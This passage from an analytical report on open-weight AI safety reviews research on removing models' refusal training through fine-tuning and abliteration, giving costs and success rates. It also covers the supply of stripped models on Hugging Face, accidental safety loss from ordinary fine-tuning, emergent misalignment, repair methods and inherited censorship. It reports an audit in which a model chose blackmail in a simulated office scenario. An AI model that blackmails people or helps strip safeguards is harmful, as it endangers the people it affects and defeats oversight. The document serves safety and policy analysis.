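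The audit's more dramatic results are harder to interpret. In a simulated office scenario, K3 used blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together's. But Agarwal tested K3 with its step-by-step reasoning on at Moonshot and off at Together, so the difference could have come from the host, the filter or the reasoning mode. Some refusal figures in the audit's appendix also differ from those in its text. The empty replies are good evidence that a host's filter can be mistaken for the model's own behaviour, but the audit does not show how much safety such a filter adds.

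If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another that serves the same weights, and a strict host may lose business to a lax one. A closed developer has less of this problem because it decides who may serve its model. Hosts also have no control over people who run models on their own machines, which is easy with the small models that make up most downloads. There seems to be no published figure for how much use of open models goes through hosts, so it is hard to say how much misuse hosts could prevent even if they all tried.

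### Closed models delegate some control too

Open and closed models differ less in this respect than premise 2 suggests. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning, and deployers routinely write a closed model's system message. Either can make a product behave in ways the developer did not choose. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways the customer did not intend, whoever owns the servers.

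Safeguards can fail even when the developer controls them. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts can bypass models' safeguards about half the time. A developer that keeps its weights private but monitors its customers poorly may prevent less harm than a conscientious host of an open model.

Still, a closed developer that delegates control can take it back. It can inspect the examples a customer wants to train on, test the resulting model, monitor its use and switch it off. It may neglect to do any of this, but it can start when something goes wrong. Moonshot cannot do the same for someone else's derivative of K3. So premise 2 is right about people who hold the weights, but not about everyone who uses an open model. A host's customers can change only what the host allows, though they can look for a more permissive host or download the weights.

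### The cost of running very large models

K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer. The easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a free program for serving models. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, it takes at least sixteen. A senior engineer at Zhipu, whom Cheung and Wang interviewed, argued that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to deploy them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models.

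This argument is reasonable for rival states, but it does not cover a criminal who wants to run one copy for a week. Hyperstack served K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week. That was a discount rate for spare capacity, which the cloud company can reclaim when it needs the machines. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Modifying a large model generally takes more memory than running it, but people can pay for that as a service too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Thinking Machines added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to the models that customers can fine-tune through its Tinker service. The operator of such a service could refuse a harmful job, which makes it another possible point of control, but only over customers who have no alternative.

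The expense of the hardware reduces the number of people who can run K3 themselves and pushes most users towards hosts, which may prevent some harm. But a safeguard should block harmful uses and allow harmless ones, and the price of hardware excludes people only by what they can pay. It keeps out a university group that wants to test K3's refusals, or a small company that wants to add better ones, but not a well-funded fraud ring. The barrier also falls whenever chips become cheaper or somebody compresses the model, and a modifier can distil K3 into a much smaller model and run that instead. Neither Moonshot nor anyone else can raise the barrier again for K3 if it proves too low.

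## Deliberate removal of safety training

Running Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware, but removing a model's refusals is cheap. The deliberate removal in premise 3 is easy to document. Researchers have removed refusals as a test since 2023, and other people have published thousands of "stripped" models, whose refusal training was deliberately removed.

### Why refusals are fragile

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so someone who wants its help with fraud only has to weaken its tendency to refuse. That tendency can depend largely on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 330 harmful requests on a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of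 the time. The version from before safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. They had not changed the weights; the model simply continued the apology in the usual way. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely. When the researchers compared the two versions word by word, they found most of the difference in the opening.

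Safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than refusing at the start of an answer. The example answers people write for training rarely begin helping with a crime and then refuse. Once a model reliably refuses at the outset, it no longer produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training has nothing there to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the way language models choose each word to fit the words before it, so that an answer that starts out harmful tends to stay harmful.

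Such a shallow change is quick to reverse. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples, six weight updates raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The opening words of its answers changed the most.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, based on the amount of data at each stage. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Further training on new material worsens the model's fit to everything it learned earlier. Ji and colleagues derive that this loss is inversely proportional to the size of the earlier dataset:

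dataset size × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If a developer used 1,000 times as much text for pretraining as for safety training, a little further training would damage the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The derivation assumes an idealised compressor and holds only up to a constant factor, so it cannot be used to predict how many examples will undo a particular model's training. In experiments, performance on the alignment data fell quickly under further training, as expected, then levelled off as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, which suggests that the problem will not go away as models grow.

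All of this evidence is about refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety evaluation, notes that researchers have traced refusals to particular components in some models, but that this does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### What removal costs

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid the safety training of a closed commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. The fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's servers, as a service open to customers, and cost less than $0.20. The researchers then tested the model on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 examples raised it to 80%. The models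 had therefore generalised from a few examples to many kinds of harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the experiment, so keeping the weights private did not by itself protect the model. But the researchers told OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI could then tighten its checks for every customer and mix safety examples into each customer's data. In the researchers' tests, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23%. Meta could not take either step for people who had already downloaded Llama 2.

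In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that safety training was no harder to remove from a much larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. Lermen and colleagues used one chip and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts (95%), while the modified one refused five (0.6%). The modified model also refused only five of another 520 prompts. Its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 62% to 63%, so the modification had not reduced its general ability. The researchers did not publish the modified model or their training data. They mainly measured refusals, which does not show whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

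The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost of removing safety training at less than $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model and less than $0.50 for one with 8 billion. It reports that better algorithms cut the computing time from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. These prices don't deter anyone who can already run the model.

These models are old, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss provide more recent evidence. Besides the specialised biology and cyber versions, OpenAI trained a version to comply with any request. It refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The result shows that a capable modifier could overcome gpt-oss's safety training.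 It is weaker evidence of what an amateur could do, because OpenAI was simulating an expert attacker with perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing.

Safety training is not consistently harder to remove from newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from several families after abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without retraining. More refusals survived in some of the newer models and fewer in others. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models differ in how well they resist the removal of safety training, and that training them to refuse again works only partly and can make them somewhat less useful.

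### What a stripped model can do

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, measuring their willingness to answer dangerous requests separately from their knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while versions with their safety training removed complied with as many as 95%. Removal hardly changed their scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

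The researchers multiplied the two figures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model that gets 85% of the test questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores about 0.04. If someone modifies it to comply with 95% of them without changing its knowledge, the score rises to about 0.81. Nearly all the original Llama 3 models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, but the versions with safety training removed scored higher as they got larger. Someone who tested only the released versions would therefore have missed the increase in danger with size.

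Multiplying the figures probably overstates that danger, because the accuracy figure comes from harmless exam questions and a model may do worse on the harmful requests it no longer refuses. Young cites a test in which removing refusals raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Removal can also damage a model. When the FAR.AI researchers used fine-tuning to remove Llama 3's safety training, its scores on ordinary trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Such losses would give people who want a capable model a reason to leave its refusals alone, but another method the researchers tried caused no clear loss of quality.

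Removing a model's refusals can change its other behaviour even where quality holds up. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two official models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions whose refusals the same modifier had removed. Each of the four models predicted whether the shares of 60 Warsaw-listed companies would rise or fall in the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks with five attempts at each prediction, giving 21,600 decisions in total. The modified Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen model 7.4 points more often, even though the original models never refused the task. Both modified models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the modified Qwen model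 and fell by 0.008 in the modified Gemma model.

The market's rise over the period does not explain the optimism, because both models in each pair received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because Fafuła used one kind of task, in Polish, and models from one modifier, whose exact method is not public. For example, a stripped model might be no more optimistic than its original about a medical diagnosis.

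These side effects would do little to stop misuse. The stripped models still followed instructions well, and slightly more optimistic answers would not deter someone who wants help with a scam. The side effects are more likely to harm deployers who choose a stripped model for a lawful purpose and assume that only its refusals have changed. For instance, a deployer who had tested the original Qwen model as a financial assistant would need to test the stripped version separately.

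### The public supply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. But a user doesn't need the skill if someone else has already published a version of the model without safeguards.

The most detailed count of these models is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It looked for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific modifiers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful training datasets.

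Such models are a small part of the platform, equal to less than 1% of the number that Laufer and colleagues mapped in 2025. But their number is growing quickly. Modifiers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months to October 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. The increase coincided with the release of a program that automates the modification. By early 2026, this program accounted for 54% of new originals. The rest, around 150 a month, still exceeded the earlier average, so the program was probably not the only cause.

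Many of the models that people modified came from the diffusion-first strategy. Models of Chinese origin were the basis for 1% of new items in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese-origin total. 10a Labs found no sign that modifiers preferred models because they were Chinese. Modifiers seem to choose Qwen because it is widely used, just as Llama leads among the Western models. This supports a modest version of the case against the strategy, which is that any developer whose open models become popular can expect people to remove their safety training. It does not show that safety training is easier to remove from Chinese models than from American ones.

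People who remove safety training also favour small models. Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the total, and many laptops can run them. The cost of running Kimi K3 therefore does not protect against most of the modified models available today.

### How copying defeats takedowns

Hugging Face can delete a stripped model or close the account that published it, but by then other users may have compressed the model and posted it on their own accounts, often in several formats for different kinds of computer. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, though the number varied widely. Other people had made about 1,800 copies from one modifier's 192 originals, and those copies would still be available if Hugging Face closed that modifier's account.

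The people who remove safety training from models are mostly different from those who copy the modified models. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published original modified models, and only 24% of them also published copies. The copiers do not appear to coordinate with the modifiers, and some run largely automatic services that convert whatever models users request.

Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, so removing those accounts would do more than removing the same number of modifiers, though it would not remove copies on other platforms or on people's own machines. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere but does not say how many of the 936 it found again, so this case is weaker evidence than the 1,800 copies it counted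 directly.

### What the search could miss

A keyword search finds models whose publishers advertise the removal of safety training with labels such as "uncensored". A fraud ring that modifies a model this way for its own use has no reason to publish it. The survey also left out private collections and ModelScope. The real number of such models is therefore probably higher, and the uncounted ones may include some of those most likely to cause harm.

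Other errors could make the count too high. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the models in a single pass and did not have people check its decisions, so nobody knows how many ordinary models it wrongly included or how many stripped ones it rejected. The survey also counts pages on Hugging Face, and two pages may hold the same weights. A label such as "uncensored" also doesn't guarantee that the removal worked. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 models described as uncensored, which found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

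*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which apparently refers to the same study, puts the models' downloads in the tens of millions. It adds that more than half of the models were in a format suited to home computers, so the 8,608 probably include many copies, like the larger of 10a Labs' figures. The number of users could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

### Lawful demand

People remove safety training from models for many reasons, and most of them may be lawful. A security tester needs to write attacks to find a client's weaknesses, and a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer. Safety-trained models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, as Kimi K3 did in Agarwal's audit even without a host's filter. One company commissioned a model with its safety training removed from a developer well known for such modifications, and sells access to it alongside mainstream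 models, which suggests that some customers will pay for fewer refusals.

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended stripped models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

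The 25% figure is only a rough guide to malicious use. The malicious category includes applications for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also any whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which is a loose test. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators. The classification has the same weaknesses as the model count, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per search probably excluded many applications in other languages. Published code is also poor evidence of use. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. However, applications classed as "ambiguous" are not necessarily harmless, since a criminal can misuse an ordinary chatbot.

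Developers of these applications seem to care more about convenience than about the supply of new stripped models. They published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, as ready-to-run copies became easier to install and several months before the jump in stripped models. The people who make these copies may therefore contribute as much to actual use as those who strip the models.

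Lawful demand is a good reason not to treat each of the 3,471 originals as an attempt to do harm, but it doesn't make the models any safer when other people use them. Removing a model's refusals for one kind of request usually removes them for others too. The ten examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo made it comply with harmful requests of nearly every kind they tested. A security tester who removes a model's safety training for legitimate work will usually get a model that will also help with fraud, and if the tester publishes it, anyone can use it for that.

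## Unintended safety loss and inherited traits in fine-tuned models

A deployer can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023 after fine-tuning safety-trained models on ordinary instruction data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps on standard instruction data.

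Accidental safety loss matters for premise 3 because it affects people who don't want to remove safeguards and so have no particular reason to check for damage.

### What harmless data can do

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured safety loss in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, then had another AI model judge the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

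| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, low-rank adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, low-rank adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 71.7 |

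Full fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to make models that had refused most harmful requests answer most of them. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Some copies gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, their rates of unsafe answers were between 59.6% and 85.7%.

A deployer might notice the damage from full fine-tuning, since Llama's MMLU score had already fallen to 55.0 after 100 examples. With an adapter, the loss of safety is easier to miss if the deployer tests only the model's knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the adapted Llama model had lost only about three points on MMLU but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful requests.

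Screening the fine-tuning data reduces the safety loss somewhat. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful data, then trained Llama on the 100 least similar. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

Published derivatives look less alarming than these laboratory models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B from Hugging Face. They averaged 50.9 out of 100 for safety, compared with 55.8 for Meta's safety-trained version. One of the eight was Meta's plain pretrained model, which never had that safety training. Excluding it reduces the average loss from 4.9 points to about 3.1. One variant scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's safety-trained version. Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B had slightly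 better safety scores than their original on average, but refused far more harmless requests.

Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages do not represent Hugging Face models as a whole. Their scoring is also noisy, since all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers. But the wide spread in their results suggests that harmless fine-tuning does not always destroy refusals. Training settings may explain some of the difference, and Guo and colleagues cite research attributing much of the damage to aggressive settings.

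### The Alignment Instability Condition

Training on unrelated material can affect a model's refusals, though the reason is not obvious. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% did almost nothing. Safety therefore seems to depend on a small part of the model. A change to the weights can be pictured as a direction in a space with one dimension per weight. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion mattered for safety, a random change would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. By this reasoning, training on mathematics problems should barely change the model in those directions.

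Springer and colleagues argue that training may miss these directions at first and then curve towards them. They measure a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to the answers its developer wants. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the skill declines by about

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to small changes in the weights. A change does more damage in directions where F is larger, and none where F is zero.

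The gradient, g, is the slope of the fine-tuning loss, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction, downhill. P picks out the part of any movement that lies in the safety-sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three properties:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: F is at least λ in each of a few directions, and its values in all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
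2. Initial orthogonality: the first update is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, so ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

The term (∇g)g describes how the gradient changes as training follows it. After a short training time t, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weights have moved by

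θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½t² (∇g)g

The second property makes the first term nearly harmless. Because of the third property, the other term moves the weights in the sensitive directions by a distance that grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. When the training data pushes directly against safety from the start, the loss grows with t², and doubling the time multiplies it by four.

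A model with only two weights, a and s, shows how this happens. Suppose that safety depends only on s, with a safety loss of 50s², and that the loss on the new task is

L = −a − as

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on L increases a at a rate of 1 + s and s at a rate of a. These rates are initially 1 and 0, so the first update is exactly at right angles to the safety-sensitive direction. But once a is above zero, raising s also improves task performance because of the term −as, so training begins to raise s. For small t, a is about t, s is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴.

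| Training time | a | s | Angle of the update towards s | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 6° | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 11° | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 21° | 0.32 |

If the task loss were −a, with no curvature, s would never change. With the curvature, a safety test at time 0.1 would detect almost no safety loss, although that loss is 256 times as large by time 0.4. A defence that only kept the first update from changing s would also fail.

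In the condition's notation, this example has λ = 100 and γ = 10, so the loss of 12.5t⁴ equals γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues give the general rate as proportional to λγ²t⁴. That formula counts the sensitivity λ twice, because their formal definition of γ already includes it, but the loss still grows as t⁴.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only when a model and a task meet all three conditions. They did not measure the third condition, because the calculation takes too much computing power for large models. Their experiments also did not test the fourth-power rate. The proof assumes that the original model behaves perfectly, and it covers only the early part of training.

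They found that a few directions dominate in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, as the first property requires. They then scored how far fine-tuning had moved each model in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, high scores identified most of the datasets that did serious damage. With adapters, the scores had no clear relation to harm, which is a serious gap because adapters are the cheap way to fine-tune.

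The harm also varied more between models than the word "inevitable" suggests. Training an adapter on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Llama 3.2's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10.

### The broken-routing account

Guo and colleagues explain the damage differently. In their account, a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then teaches it to turn that recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning breaks this connection near the model's output but leaves the recognition intact.

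The best evidence for this is how easily refusals return. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% in models trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same for models trained on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. Starting the answer with an apology also lowered the rate without any retraining, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This fits the earlier finding that safety training works largely by changing the first few words of an answer.

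The measurements of curvature are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found, like Springer and colleagues, that a few directions dominate, but also that safety training makes refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes across most of the network. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that this renewed sensitivity makes refusals fragile. However, they calculate sensitivity from the corrections that further training on refusals would make, which are small while a model refuses reliably and grow when it stops. The lost refusals may therefore have caused part of the increase.

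Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the next word, so the copy would probably have worked wherever the damage began, and the result doesn't prove that the last layer is at fault.

The two explanations are compatible, since curvature could move the weights while the harm still occurs mainly near the output. Springer and colleagues call for methods that track the sensitive directions throughout training, but these do not yet exist in a practical form. If Guo and colleagues are right, a deployer may need only a short repair after fine-tuning. The recovery results support this simpler remedy, at least for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models tested.

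### Emergent misalignment

As mentioned earlier, models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, in an experiment with GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code answered "end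 the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. The insecure copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below the secure ones, and those of Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three other models showed the effect in one run. Larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67), but only three of the open models had more than 200 billion parameters, so any size threshold is uncertain.

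Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found a stopping point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not measurably worse than the secure copy. In the other two, the models had learned 75% and 87% of it. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers stop training partway, but training at 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

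Early stopping worked less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without misalignment. This is partly unsurprising, since the training data taught models to disregard patients' safety and the benchmark includes questions about human safety. Early stopping may also hide the problem without removing it, since the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

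These experiments used bad training data, so they do not show that a deployer with good data should expect emergent misalignment. The danger is greater for deployers whose data is worse than they think, such as a company that fine-tunes a very large model on old code full of security flaws. To stop training before misalignment emerges, the company would have to save versions throughout training and test how each one behaves outside coding.

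### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Two methods published in 2026 restore refusals in fine-tuned models without retraining. Both compare the original safety-trained model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and treat the difference as a "refusal direction". They then adjust the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that signal.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues present a method called SPECTRA in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). It mainly adjusts the parts of the model that are most active on harmful prompts, so that ordinary answers change little. They tested it on five public fine-tuned models, using harmful requests from each model's field and an automated jailbreak called GCG.

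| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe answers in its own field, before and after | Successful GCG attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.78% → 11.56% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.44% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | 66% → 1% |

The repair worked best on Gemma 2 and did little for the Llama 2 finance model. Its few side effects were largest in the Gemma 2 finance model, where refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points and the score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 91 to 86. The Llama 2 models had refused every plain harmful request in a standard test even before the repair, so a deployer who ran only that test would have found nothing to fix.

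Han and Takahashi put their repair in a small adapter. It is extracted once from the original model and can then be attached to any of its derivatives, or detached if it causes trouble. They scored each group of derivatives from 0 to 100, with higher scores better on every measure.

| Average score | Llama 3.2 1B: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Qwen3 1.7B: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
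| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The repaired models resisted harmful requests better than the originals, but they also refused more harmless requests than before the repair. Three of the eight Llama variants got worse overall. In another test, on four derivatives of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, resistance to harmful requests improved by 5.6 points, but the overall average fell from 50.8 to 50.5.

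A small deployer could afford the computing, since Han and Takahashi extracted an adapter for a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters in one to two minutes on a single Nvidia V100, an old chip. The deployer would also need access to the weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and a copy of the original safety-trained model. That copy is easy to get if the derivative's history is on record, but may be impossible to get if somebody merged several models without saying which. SPECTRA needs separate settings for each model. A deployer may also have to make its own adapter, because Han and Takahashi intend to release theirs in stages, as people could misuse them to weaken refusals.

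Testing will probably take more work than the repair. Han and Takahashi found the side effects by running 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. A deployer could use fewer, but without any tests it would not know whether its model needed repair, or whether the repair had made a customer-service assistant refuse ordinary questions. Someone who can still retrain the model might do better with the ten safety examples that worked for Guo and colleagues.

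### What derivatives keep

Fine-tuning undoes some of the original developer's choices and leaves others in place. This complicates the conclusion that the last modifier or deployer determines how safe a product is. Modifiers can change an inherited trait, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't know it is there.

Political censorship is the best-documented example. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that a Chinese developer whose models must be legal in China has to consider content restrictions at every stage, from collecting data to fine-tuning. Some of the resulting censorship is in the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 and trained it to imitate the finished version's internal activity on harmless text. The imitation carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions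 about China, so post-training had apparently changed how the model handles those questions specifically. The same procedure found no such gap in Llama 2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identified an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Evidence also suggests that censorship can pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, which found that R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it. DeepSeek built its own distilled versions of R1 on both Qwen and Llama, so starting from an American model may not prevent this. *Bilingual Bias* reports both outright refusals and evasive answers. Evasive answers are harder to detect, because a user may mistake one for an ordinary summary and a test that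 counts refusals will miss it.

Developers who adapt a model can reduce this censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it a "substantial but partly editable component" of R1's behaviour, and describes independent groups that weakened it by fine-tuning the model on factual answers or editing its weights, with little loss of ability. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise report that investigators found the censorship fairly easy to remove. But a company that adapts Qwen to process invoices has no reason to try. The censorship matters more for Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model.

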